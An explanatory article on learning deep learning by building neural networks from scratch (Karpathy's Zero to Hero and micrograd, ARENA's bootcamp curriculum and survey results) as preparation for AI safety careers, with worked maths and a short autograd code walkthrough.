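# Code-along courses that build neural networks from scratch, as preparation for AI safety work

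## The courses, the explainers and the work they prepare for

In a code-along course on deep learning, the learner writes a working neural network step by step with the instructor. A neural network is software whose behaviour comes from numbers that it adjusts to fit example data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One of the best-known such courses is "Neural Networks: Zero to Hero", a free series of YouTube lectures by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It starts from high-school calculus and works up to a small version of the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

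Some newcomers to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, take such a course as preparation. They may be preparing for a first research project or for a safety programme, which is a bootcamp or fellowship, such as ARENA or MATS, that trains people for technical work in the field. Other newcomers start with visual explainers, which are videos or interactive pages that show how a neural network works without requiring the learner to program one. How much of either a person later uses depends on the job, and understanding the jobs requires some vocabulary.

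### Predicting the next letter of a name

Much of Karpathy's course uses one small task, predicting the next letter of a first name from the letters before it. This is enough to introduce nearly every term. The names come from a file of about 32,000 (emma, olivia, ava and so on). Karpathy's *microgpt*, a 200-line program with a written guide from February 2026, does this task with a miniature GPT, and the numbers below come from it.

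A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. Here every letter is a token, and one extra token marks where a name starts and ends, for 27 in total. Commercial models mostly use pieces of words, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. A language model is a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each possible next token. After "e", "m", "m", it returns 27 probabilities, including one for "a". To generate a name, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws the end marker. After training, microgpt produces invented names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

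The model calculates the probabilities by doing arithmetic on the input and a set of stored numbers called parameters. There are 4,192 parameters in microgpt and hundreds of billions in a large commercial model. They start as small random values, so the first predictions are close to random guessing.

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For a single letter it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. If the model gave "a" a probability of 1 after "emm", the loss is 0. At $p=0.5$ it is 0.69, at $p=0.1$ it is 2.30, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The program averages this over the letters of a name. Guessing equally among 27 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 27\approx 3.3$, which is about where microgpt begins. After 1,000 training steps the loss is about 2.37, which means the model's typical probability for the right letter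 (the geometric mean) has risen from just under 4% to about 9%. The loss cannot reach zero on this task because many names share the same opening letters, such as "em", and then continue differently.

Training is the search for parameter values that give a lower loss. For each parameter there is a slope: how much the loss changes if that one number goes up slightly. The list of all 4,192 slopes is the gradient. Suppose one parameter has a slope of 4. Raising it by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.004, so it ought to go down. Gradient descent is the rule that moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

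$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With $\eta=0.01$ the parameter in the example falls by 0.04, and the loss falls by about 0.16 if the slope stays the same over that distance. The slope usually changes a little, so the steps have to be small. The update rule in microgpt is Adam, a refinement that adapts the step for each parameter. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass by applying the chain rule from the loss to the inputs, and an autograd engine is software that does this automatically. Most researchers use the one in PyTorch, a Python library that works on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions.

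The simplest language model for names predicts each letter from only the one before it, so after "emm" it uses just the last "m". A transformer, the network design behind GPT models, can use all the earlier letters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 16 numbers in microgpt, and passes the vectors through layers that alternate two operations. First, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Karpathy's illustration, a head at the second "m" of "emma" might give a high weight to the earlier "e" and so carry forward the fact that a vowel came recently. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both operations add their output to the vector at that position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which differ from one input to the next, unlike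 its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

### Writing the network or watching it

Karpathy describes the series in its code repository, *nn zero to hero*, as videos "where we code and train neural networks together". In practice the learner watches a few minutes, pauses, types the same lines into a notebook (a document that holds both code and its output), runs them, and works out why the result differs from the one on screen. Each lecture also comes with exercises, and at the end the learner has a working program.

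Learners use a visual explainer by watching, scrolling or dragging a slider. *MicroGPT Visualized* explains Karpathy's 200-line program with diagrams, animations and interactive visualisations, and the reader can finish it without writing any code. The animated videos on the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown are also visual explainers. *MicroGPT and Interactive Walkthrough*, from June 2026, falls between an explainer and a code-along course. It combines visuals on the same program with exercises, for people who want to evaluate and audit AI systems. The distinction depends more on what the learner does than on the format, so somebody who watches a Karpathy lecture without typing any code is using it as a visual explainer.

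### Two kinds of working day

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A researcher spends much of the day in a code notebook, working with a model that somebody else trained. They run prompts through it, record the activations at some layer, plot them, and look for a pattern, such as a direction in the residual stream that separates cheerful text from gloomy text. Then they intervene by adding that direction to the activations while the model writes, and check whether the output becomes more cheerful. They spend a lot of their time confused about what is happening, and much of the rest trying to disprove their own explanations. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he wants the field to do "model biology" on real cases of worrying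 behaviour. He has also come to favour probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations.

Research engineering is writing, running and debugging the code that machine learning experiments depend on. On the course page, Karpathy describes the usual development process as a lot of reading documentation, tracking tensor shapes and moving between notebooks and a code repository. When the models are large, much of the work is meant to avoid wasting money. A wrong optimiser setting in a full-size training run can cost millions of dollars of computing, so teams first run many smaller experiments to predict the right settings. A research engineer may also spend days preparing data or making a program use its graphics processors (GPUs) properly.

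The two jobs overlap, and one person may do both on a small team. But interpretability researchers seldom train a language model from scratch, and research engineers can work for a long time without having to explain what a single attention head does.

### The "Zero to Hero" syllabus

Long before he made these videos, Karpathy designed and taught Stanford's first deep learning class, CS231n, while he was a doctoral student there. According to his own biography, enrolment grew from 150 in 2015 to 750 in 2017. He was a founding member of OpenAI, led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, and returned to OpenAI from 2023 to 2024. In May 2026, Axios reported that he was joining the pre-training team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and would help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research (*OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*).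 He told his followers that he plans to return to education "in time".

The course page lists eight lectures, totalling 14 hours and 32 minutes, and still marks the syllabus as "ongoing". A later lecture, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* (2024), adds about four hours and was still the last in the series in April 2026. The table gives Karpathy's lengths, and its last column combines his descriptions with those in *The Zero-to-Hero Lecture Arc*, a reading map of the series. "Makemore" is what Karpathy calls the project that makes more names.

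| Lecture | Length | What exists at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Micrograd | 2h25m | An autograd engine for single numbers, and a small network trained with it |
| 2. Makemore: bigrams | 1h57m | A model that predicts each letter from the one before it |
| 3. Makemore: multilayer perceptron | 1h15m | A network that predicts a letter from the previous three |
| 4. Makemore: activations, gradients, BatchNorm | 1h55m | A more stable network, with plots that show whether training is healthy |
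| 5. Makemore: backpropagation by hand | 1h55m | A handwritten backward pass through the whole network |
| 6. Makemore: WaveNet | 56m | A deeper network that merges letters in a tree |
| 7. Let's build GPT | 1h56m | A small transformer that writes imitation Shakespeare |
| 8. The GPT tokenizer | 2h13m | A program that splits text into tokens as GPT models do |
| Later: reproducing GPT-2 | about 4h | A 124-million-parameter model comparable to OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 |

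The stated prerequisites are "solid programming (Python)" and introductory maths, such as derivatives and the Gaussian distribution. For the first lecture, Karpathy asks only for basic Python and a vague memory of school calculus. Learners disagree about whether this is enough. In suioir's *Neural Networks* thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, from January 2026, a computer science graduate who had only used small matrices, for graphics, could follow everything up to the tiny GPT. Another commenter did not know enough to understand the first video, and a third thought people from neighbouring fields might find the pace slow. The prerequisites are probably about right for working programmers but too low for everyone else.

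Hours of video are a bad guide to hours of work. Song (2026), in *I Spent a Week Studying Karpathy's Zero to Hero*, estimated that each two-hour video takes closer to ten hours if one reproduces the code and exercises. The first four lectures took Song a whole week, which fits: four times ten hours is a full working week. Five days later, in *Finishing Karpathy's Zero to Hero, Including GPT-2* (2026), Song had completed the playlist and put the whole at one or two weeks of focused effort. At five hours of work per hour of video, the nine lectures in the table would take a little over 90 hours, so Song either sped up in the second half or worked very long days. Song had also met many of the ideas before, in books and articles. This is one person's diary, and a beginner would do well to plan for three full-time weeks, or about three months at eight hours a week. (The reading map calls the series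 a 30-hour course, which is too long for the video and, on Song's experience, far too short for the work.)

Only the GPT-2 lecture requires spending money. Song rented eight data-centre GPUs for it and spent about $34, including set-up. The earlier lectures run on an ordinary computer, though Song found the sixth and seventh uncomfortably slow without a GPU.

For people short of time, Song recommends lectures 1, 2, 3 and 7, which come to seven and a half hours of video. *The Zero-to-Hero Lecture Arc* warns that skipping lectures "will burn you", and ranks lecture 4 as the most important for understanding why training fails. Karpathy recommends watching the earlier makemore videos before the GPT lecture, because it assumes knowledge of the basics of language modelling and PyTorch. Song's route includes the two lectures that introduce those basics, so it should be enough to reach a working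 transformer. But it leaves out lecture 4, on diagnosing a network that trains badly, which is the worst one for a future research engineer to miss.

### Other courses that build from scratch

Sebastian Raschka's book *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* also has the reader build and pre-train a language model. Manning's *Sebastian Raschka* page offers a companion video course of 17 hours and 15 minutes. The book's 440-page sequel came out in 2026. It starts with a small existing model, Qwen3, and has the reader program the methods that make such a model reason at length before it answers, as Raschka explains in *Build a Reasoning Model From Scratch Is Out*.

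CS336, "Language Modeling from Scratch", is much harder. Stanford ran the current edition in spring 2026 and puts its lectures on YouTube. The five assignments cover building a complete transformer, training quickly on several GPUs, scaling laws, filtering raw web data, and reinforcement learning on maths problems. Students get very little starter code and write at least ten times as much code as in other classes. They need experience with deep learning before they begin. One commenter in kristianpaul's *CS336* thread (2026), who had a decent foundation in the subject, needed several months of evenings and weekends to do most of the 2025 assignments. For most people this is a course to take after "Zero to Hero".

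The free fast.ai course, "Practical Deep Learning for Coders", teaches in the opposite order. Its students train a useful image classifier in the first lesson, using a library that hides nearly all of the machinery, and learn how that machinery works in later lessons. They reach gradients some weeks into the course, whereas Karpathy's students spend nearly all of their first two and a half hours on them.

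## What AI safety programmes recommend and teach

ARENA and ARBOx (a two-week bootcamp in Oxford) select applicants for their existing skills and do not require "Zero to Hero" or any other particular course. The recommendations that name Karpathy come from careers advisers and researchers, and range from one entry in a long list to advice to watch a specific lecture.

### Recommendations and entry requirements

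80,000 Hours drew up *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, a list of 67 resources, with its advisers. It published the list in June 2025 and has edited it since. "Zero to Hero" is one of five courses on the list. The others are ARENA's curriculum, BlueDot Impact's course on AI alignment, Google's machine learning course and a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Just beneath Karpathy's course, 80,000 Hours suggests 3Blue1Brown's deep learning videos as a friendly introduction. The list doesn't advise readers which course to take first or whether to take more than one. Inclusion means little more than that the advisers think a course is worth a newcomer's time.

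The same list links to a guide by Gabriel Mukobi that divides the route to a research engineering job into seven levels, from the basic arguments about AI risk to original experiments. One goal of the fourth level, deep learning, is to write an autograd engine. The learner needs only one of three resources for this: Karpathy's micrograd lecture, MiniTorch, in which the learner rebuilds the core of PyTorch, or Autodidax, which covers the same ground for the rival library JAX. 3Blue1Brown's neural network videos are optional at this level. Mukobi was not yet a research engineer at the time and compiled the guide from other people's advice.

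Neel Nanda and Jess Smith make the firmest recommendation in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, which tells readers who want most of the benefit for a fraction of the effort to focus on Karpathy's micrograd lecture. They think fast.ai is a good introduction but more work than an interpretability researcher needs. After the lecture, they want the learner to fill in a template of GPT-2, without copying and pasting, until the code passes the template's tests. Someone who can do this, in their view, basically understands the transformer in full. The guide is old, and Nanda now sends readers to later advice.

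The optional preparation for a reading group at MIT, *Week 0*, consists of about two hours of explanatory videos by 3Blue1Brown, which the organisers consider "fully sufficient". Karpathy's micrograd lecture is one of several extras for people who want to go deeper. The organisers want participants to be able to explain roughly how training works and what a transformer consists of, and say hands-on expertise is not the aim. That seems right for a discussion group, but it would be poor preparation for a bootcamp where people write code all day.

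Programmes base their entry requirements on skills. For its 2026 programme, ARENA looked for people who could code well in Python and knew some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Applicants also had to care about AI safety and have an idea of how they might contribute. A few weeks before the start, ARENA sends participants a notebook of exercises on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a library for rearranging tensors. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI, 2026) asks ARBOx applicants for basic familiarity with Python, linear algebra and AI safety, and warns that many more people meet this standard than it can accept. An earlier two-week bootcamp in Cambridge expected no machine learning knowledge but considered Python and basic linear algebra crucial (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*).

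ARENA also gives applicants a coding test and specifically mentions Python when describing the technical ability it selects for. Someone with weak Python skills would therefore benefit more from practising Python than from starting another lecture on neural networks.

### What participants build at ARENA

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) ran for the eighth time from 25 May to 26 June 2026, in London. It began with an optional week on neural network fundamentals. The next three weeks covered transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), and evaluations (tests of what a language model can and will do). Participants spent the last week on a project of their own.

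On a normal day, ARENA participants program in pairs, working through exercises that each isolate one small idea. Unlike viewers of Karpathy's code-along course, who see each line of code before they type it, the pairs have to come up with the code themselves. They can look at a solution or call a teaching assistant when they get stuck.

The work begins with tensors, and one way to practise them is to write a small ray tracer, a program that draws a picture of a three-dimensional object. For each pixel it follows a straight line from the camera and finds out which part of the object the line hits. If the camera is at $O$, the line has direction $D$, and the surface contains a triangle with corners $A$, $B$ and $C$, the program has to solve

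$$O + sD = A + u(B-A) + v(C-A)$$

for $s$, $u$ and $v$. The line hits the triangle if none of the three is negative and $u+v\le 1$. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels and an object of 400 triangles give four million of these little problems. An ordinary Python loop would crawl through them, so the learner arranges them all in one tensor and solves them together. No neural network is involved. But keeping track of which dimension holds the pixels and which holds the triangles is the same skill that a transformer demands later, with words and attention heads in their place. Nanda and Smith consider the handling of tensors, and multiplication in particular, the main way beginners hurt themselves in PyTorch.

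Participants next build an image classifier. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across a picture, so that the same few weights can detect an edge wherever it occurs. Participants write the layers, combine them into blocks, and stack the blocks into a ResNet, a deep network in which every block adds its output to its input. A transformer's residual stream works the same way, which is one reason a day on images is useful to people who will work on language.

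After that they write optimisers, the update rules of training. Adam, the one in microgpt, takes only a few lines:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2 \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the current slope for a parameter $\theta$, and $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the slope and of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one parameter has a steady slope of 4 and another a steady slope of 0.004. Plain gradient descent would move the first a thousand times as far. Adam divides each slope by its typical size, so both move by about $\eta$ per step.

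Participants then write their own small version of PyTorch's autograd engine. ARENA's exercise works on whole arrays, so learners also have to keep track of the arrays' shapes, whereas Karpathy's micrograd works on single numbers. The week also covers two kinds of image generator, which matter less for what follows.

ARENA's second week begins with the transformer. Participants build GPT-2 from scratch, train a model and generate text from it. One participant told ARENA that on the day they built GPT-2 they felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours". Karpathy's students also build a GPT, but they prepare for it with five lectures on predicting the letters of names, while ARENA's participants prepare by working with images.

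### Where the exercises came from

O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in their report on ARENA's second run that its curriculum combined Hilton's course with a bootcamp by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Redwood planned the bootcamp with Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports work in the field. Their invitation, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021), described a week on PyTorch, then a week on writing GPT-2 and BERT, another early transformer, from scratch. Redwood ran the bootcamp in January and August 2022 and has no plans to run it again.

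ARENA's schedule clearly resembles that of the January bootcamp. In the bootcamp's first week, according to Redwood Research's later account, participants wrote a renderer, a ResNet, several optimisers and a simple clone of part of PyTorch. They also loaded the weights of a trained ResNet into their own code, which is a good check because a mistake in one layer will usually make the network's outputs wrong.

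Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who helped design the curriculum, thought people would learn machine learning much faster by first implementing small things, since they would find out within minutes whether each one worked. Many people instead start by reading papers or trying to replicate a whole paper at once. Participants were surprised by how much they liked Shlegeris's approach and by how little of the material was about alignment. He said there was little alignment material because alignment research on machine learning systems needs basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general.

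Redwood hired three of the 28 participants in that first bootcamp and three of the teaching assistants. These hires are better evidence that the bootcamp worked than a satisfaction score, because Redwood was spending its own money. However, the bootcamp also let Redwood assess these people's programming for several weeks, and some of them might have been good enough to hire on the first day.

Hilton's curriculum is harder to use alone. Its papers and exercises are for people who already know the basics of deep learning, and Hilton expects most of them to find it challenging without a mentor. One learner needed around 20 hours for the opening exercise, training a transformer on Shakespeare, according to *Replicating Decoder-only Transformer by using William Shakespeare Corpus*. Karpathy's GPT lecture has the same goal and would take about ten hours at the rate Song estimated for a two-hour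 video. This comparison rests on only two people's accounts, but having to find the code oneself could plausibly double the time.

The organisers of the Cambridge bootcamp based it on Redwood's, ARBOx teaches a compressed version of ARENA's syllabus, and ML4Good, another training programme, asked to use parts of ARENA's material. Almost all of these programmes therefore have people write a transformer from scratch. Because the organisers adapted one another's exercises, their agreement is weaker evidence that this is good preparation than it would be if several groups had tested alternatives and reached the same answer.

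A little evidence from ARENA suggests that participants prefer to build from scratch. In the second run, those who had come to learn about training at scale and about RLHF, a method that trains a model on human preferences, felt they had learned only a little. They had used existing libraries that hid the details, and would have liked to work from first principles. O'Rourke and McDougall decided to have people implement more from scratch. They also noted that fewer people had tested those chapters beforehand, which could explain some of the low ratings.

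### What the 2026 survey measured

ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, far more than for any earlier run, and accepted 30 or 35 of them (its report gives both figures), which is 5 or 6%. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. Of those 26, twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one, eight had already worked or done research in AI safety, and four had been professional software engineers for more than a year.

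All 26 rated their own skills before the first day and again on the last day, on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). These are the averages.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Building a one-layer transformer | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 |
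| Evaluating language models | 3.7 | 7.3 |

The "before" column is more useful to someone preparing to apply. ARENA's stated requirements do not include transformers, but the average participant arrived fairly confident that they could build a small one. Many participants had probably gone well beyond the requirements through a degree, a job, or a course like Karpathy's.

The gains in self-ratings are large, and some of the questions were quite concrete. It is harder for people to overrate their ability to build a particular kind of agent that they programmed two weeks earlier than their knowledge of "reinforcement learning" in general. The average rating for building that agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. On the transformer question, 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks at the end.

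But the scores cannot show how much the fundamentals week contributed. Participants gave their second ratings four weeks after it ended, and they had used PyTorch throughout, so the rise from 4.3 to 7.0 covers the whole programme. They were also motivated people with five weeks free who would have learned something elsewhere, and there was no comparison group to show how much.

People's standards can also change as they learn, so a 5 in June may not mean the same as a 5 in May. ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. Most thought they were broadly right. A significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would make the true gain smaller than the table suggests, and two said they had overestimated themselves, which would make it larger. The question is sensible, but the answers are also self-ratings.

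ARENA participants estimated that they would have needed 2.6 weeks to learn the fundamentals equally well alone, and 9.6 weeks to learn the material from all four taught weeks. At 40 hours a week, the fundamentals would take about 100 hours, close to the roughly 90 that "Zero to Hero" seems to take. Nobody had tried learning the material alone, and one participant doubted that speed was the main benefit, because ARENA had provided the structure and motivation for the learning to happen at all. That fits the experience of many people who have started a long video course and soon stopped.

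Job outcomes so far provide little evidence of whether the programme helps participants get jobs in AI safety. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the programme began. Two others were in hiring processes that came about because they attended the programme.

After the second run, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures other than self-reporting, such as marking final projects for depth of understanding and quality of code. The 2026 report still relies mostly on surveys. ARENA could run a better study because it already gives applicants a coding test and turns away hundreds of them. It could give an equivalent test on the last day to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place.

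The evidence from ARBOx has the same weakness. Participants gave it an average of 9.15 out of 10 for helping them develop technical skills. Lester, who has worked on ARBOx's admissions and evaluation, warns that reports at the end of a programme can mislead, and has begun a six-month follow-up. Lester also thinks much of the value lies in confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people find hard to get from doing the same exercises at home. If so, self-rated confidence measures part of the benefit directly, even though it is a poor substitute for a test of skill.

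### How much to do, and in what order

The advisers agree that a future interpretability researcher or research engineer should write a transformer, but disagree about how much should come before it and how soon to move on.

Nanda now advises people to learn the bare minimum and start doing research. He recommends spending at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, on the basics. In that time, learners should code a simple transformer such as GPT-2 and pick up a handful of interpretability techniques. He recommends ARENA's transformer day and his own videos for the coding. Learners should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects that last one to five days each. After that, they should work on more ambitious projects in sprints of a week or two, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising.

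He argues that people learn faster once they have a project, because it shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter. He warns academics against reading papers for months before writing any code. A long course can cause a similar delay. If all of "Zero to Hero" counts towards the month, the course takes up nearly half of that time.

Mukobi's route is much longer. Each level takes 100 to 200 hours, so a learner spends 500 to 1,000 hours before starting the sixth level, which is reimplementing research papers. The route is longer partly because it includes learning Python, whereas Nanda assumes learners already know Python and some introductory machine learning. The rest of the difference comes from the kind of work each route prepares people for. Nanda's month is meant to get people started on independent research, and he says that most industry labs expect considerably stronger engineering,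 which takes much longer to acquire.

ARENA recommends its fundamentals week even to people who already know the material, and 25 of the 27 participants who started in 2026 took it. One graduate of an earlier run, advising people who study alone, is more selective. This graduate rates the transformer and ResNet days as very important, the latter partly because it gives practice in assembling a network from modules. The graduate says people can skip the ray tracer, since the preparatory notebook already covers tensors. They can also skip the day on backpropagation, which the graduate considers conceptually important, because a researcher can use PyTorch's gradients without having written the code that computes them.

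Both pieces of advice make sense in their own setting. A bootcamp needs everyone to reach the second week together, or it becomes difficult to pair people up. Someone studying at home doesn't have this problem, and each extra day of preparation delays their start on research. Still, the graduate already knew much of the theory before ARENA, and a beginner who skips backpropagation altogether may have little idea what a gradient is. Karpathy's first lecture covers the central idea in one video, and someone who has worked through it properly can skip ARENA's longer version, at least if they are heading for interpretability.

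Lester accepts that a minority of ARENA's notebooks hold most of its value, and that many people get more than 40% of ARENA's benefit from ARBOx in 40% of the time. But Lester still expects most people with five free weeks to learn more at ARENA. When ARBOx surveyed 19 participants in its second run, 14 were happy with two weeks and five wanted longer.

People who do not get a place at ARENA can still use its exercises, which it publishes for independent study. It also runs a Slack group where learners can find partners. People studying independently are unlikely to keep up with the course timetable. Participants in London program for six or seven hours a day with a partner who can often help when they get stuck, yet in 2026 some got only about halfway through the interpretability material. Someone doing the exercises one day a week would take about five months to cover the four taught weeks.

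The graduate suggests a short trial to find out whether studying alone will work. The learner does enough of the preparatory notebook to get by, then the ResNet day, then the transformer day, and records how long each one takes. Someone who finishes all three has done the most important exercises and can use those times to decide about the rest.

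## Building an engine that computes gradients

Nanda and Smith tell future interpretability researchers to watch only one Karpathy lecture, which is about writing an autograd engine. ARENA sets the same task, though one of its graduates would skip that day. Karpathy put the code for his engine, micrograd, online in 2020, and he writes it again from an empty notebook in *The spelled-out intro to neural networks and backpropagation*, the first lecture of "Zero to Hero". *micrograd* has about 100 lines for the engine and about 50 for a small neural network library on top of it. Other teachers have reused it. Windows on Theory's *Yet another backpropagation tutorial* (2020) copies the essential parts into a lesson for a Harvard course, and Boston University's *NN II* fits the central class into about 63 lines.

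### Two ways to find a slope

Karpathy starts by estimating a slope numerically. The function $f(x)=3x^2-4x+5$ equals 20 at $x=3$. If $x$ goes up by 0.001, $f$ goes up to about 20.014, so the slope there is about 14. This matches the derivative, $6x-4$, which equals 14 at $x=3$.

Nudging works for any calculation and requires no calculus, but it takes an extra run of the whole calculation for every parameter. With microgpt's 4,192 parameters, a program would have to run the model 4,193 times for a single training step. The answers are also approximate, because the slope changes over a large nudge and rounding errors dominate the result of a tiny one.

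Backpropagation avoids both problems. Its backward pass takes at most about five times as many operations as the forward calculation, however many parameters there are, according to *Chapter 28* of an online university textbook, which also builds a version of micrograd. Seppo Linnainmaa invented the method in a master's thesis in Helsinki in 1970, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized it as "backpropagation" in 1986.

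### The Value object

To go back through a calculation, a program needs a record of it. Ordinary Python works out $2\times(-3)$, keeps the $-6$ and discards where it came from. Micrograd therefore wraps every number in an object called a Value, which holds the number, its slope, the Values that produced it (its parents), and a small function that passes slopes back to those parents. This is a shortened version:

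```python
import math

class Value:
    def __init__(self, data, parents=()):
        self.data = data               # the number
        self.grad = 0.0                # slope of the final result
        self.parents = parents         # the Values that produced it
        self.send_back = lambda: None  # inputs have nothing to do

    def __add__(self, other):
        out = Value(self.data + other.data, (self, other))
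        def send_back():
            self.grad += out.grad
            other.grad += out.grad
        out.send_back = send_back
        return out

    def __mul__(self, other):
        out = Value(self.data * other.data, (self, other))
        def send_back():
            self.grad += other.data * out.grad
            other.grad += self.data * out.grad
        out.send_back = send_back
        return out

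    def tanh(self):
        t = math.tanh(self.data)
        out = Value(t, (self,))
        def send_back():
            self.grad += (1 - t * t) * out.grad
        out.send_back = send_back
        return out
```

When Python meets `a + b`, it looks for a method named `__add__` on `a` and runs it. Programmers call this operator overloading. The learner writes an ordinary formula, and each `+` or `*` creates a new Value that points to its parents. By the time Python has the answer, it has also built a graph of the whole calculation. (Karpathy's code calls the parents "children", because he pictures the graph from the output backwards. This confuses people.)

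Each operation needs only its own rule. In the table, $g$ is the slope of the final result with respect to $z$, the operation's output.

| Operation | What the inputs receive |
|---|---|
| $z=x+y$ | $x$ and $y$ both receive $g$ |
| $z=xy$ | $x$ receives $y\,g$, and $y$ receives $x\,g$ |
| $z=\tanh x$ | $x$ receives $(1-z^2)\,g$ |

The tanh function squashes any number to between −1 and 1. All three rules multiply the incoming slope by a local slope, as the chain rule requires. Karpathy illustrates this with an example from Wikipedia. If a car travels twice as fast as a bicycle, and the bicycle four times as fast as a walker, the car travels eight times as fast as the walker.

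The remaining piece is the backward pass, another method of the same class:

```python
    def backward(self):
        order, seen = [], set()
        def visit(v):
            if v not in seen:
                seen.add(v)
                for p in v.parents:
                    visit(p)
                order.append(v)
        visit(self)
        self.grad = 1.0
        for v in reversed(order):
            v.send_back()
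```

The first half is a topological sort, which puts every Value in the list after all of its parents. The second half goes through the list backward. The order matters because one Value may feed several later operations, and its slope is incomplete until each of them has contributed. If its function ran too early, it would pass an incomplete slope to everything before it. The pass starts by setting the slope of the final result to 1, since that is its slope with respect to itself. If the learner forgets this line, every slope comes out as zero.

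Most of the trouble at this stage comes from Python. Karpathy at first stored `send_back()` with the brackets (his function has a different name), so Python ran the function immediately and stored its empty result. He left the resulting error in the video. The short class above also fails on `a + 1`, because the plain number 1 has no `data`. Even after that is fixed, `2 * a` fails, because Python first tries the integer's own multiplication method, which can't handle a Value. The full version wraps plain numbers in Values and adds a fallback method for the reversed order.

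### One calculation, forwards and backwards

The lecture's main example is $L=(ab+c)f$, with $a=2$, $b=-3$, $c=10$ and $f=-2$. The intermediate results are $e=ab$ and $d=e+c$, so the forward pass gives $e=-6$, $d=4$ and $L=-8$. The backward pass then fills in the slopes in this table from top to bottom.

| Value | Number | Slope of $L$ | Where the slope comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=df$ | −8 | 1 | starting point |
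| $f$ | −2 | 4 | the value of $d$ |
| $d=e+c$ | 4 | −2 | the value of $f$ |
| $c$ | 10 | −2 | copied from $d$ |
| $e=ab$ | −6 | −2 | copied from $d$ |
| $a$ | 2 | 6 | $b$ times the slope for $e$: $(-3)\times(-2)$ |
| $b$ | −3 | −4 | $a$ times the slope for $e$: $2\times(-2)$ |

Karpathy considers the row for $c$ the crux. $L$ depends on $c$ only through $d$. Raising $c$ by a small amount raises $d$ by the same amount, and each unit increase in $d$ changes $L$ by −2, so the slope for $c$ is $1\times(-2)$. The same reasoning gives the rows for $e$, $a$ and $b$.

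A learner can check any row by nudging the variable slightly and recomputing $L$. With $a=2.001$, the product $ab$ is −6.003, adding 10 gives 3.997, and multiplying by −2 gives −7.994. $L$ has risen by 0.006 for a nudge of 0.001, so the slope is 6. Karpathy checks nearly every slope this way as he goes, a technique programmers call a gradient check. It's probably the most useful habit in the lecture, since it works just as well on a formula the learner doesn't yet understand.

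The slopes can also be used to raise or lower $L$. If each of the four inputs moves by 0.01 times its own slope, $a$ becomes 2.06, $b$ becomes −3.04, $c$ becomes 9.98 and $f$ becomes −1.96. The predicted rise in $L$ is $0.01\times(36+16+4+16)=0.72$. The actual rise is about 0.71, to −7.29, because the slopes change slightly as the inputs move. Training subtracts these amounts instead of adding them, because it has to lower the loss.

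Karpathy next does the same for one neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a number called the bias, and applies tanh. With inputs 2 and 0, weights −3 and 1 and a bias of about 6.88, the sum is 0.88 and the output is 0.707. The local slope of tanh is $1-0.707^2=0.5$, so the first weight has a slope of $2\times0.5=1$. The second weight has a slope of 0 because its input is 0, so changing it doesn't affect the output.

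He also rebuilds tanh from smaller operations, as $(e^{2n}-1)/(e^{2n}+1)$, where $n$ is the sum. The graph becomes much longer, but the slopes on the inputs and weights are identical. So someone writing an engine can make each operation as large or small as they like, provided they know its local slope. The same neuron built in PyTorch gives the same numbers.

### Why slopes have to add up, and then go back to zero

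In the class above, every rule uses `+=`, which adds to the existing slope. Karpathy first writes a plain `=`, which works in his earlier examples because they use each Value only once. He then tries $b=a+a$. The slope for $a$ should be 2, since $b=2a$. But both inputs are the same object, so the rule sets its slope to 1 twice. With `+=`, the slope goes from 0 to 1 to 2.

Neural networks constantly reuse values in this way. Each weight takes part in the calculation for every example, and its slope is the sum of all those effects. An engine that used plain `=` would keep only the last contribution it processed.

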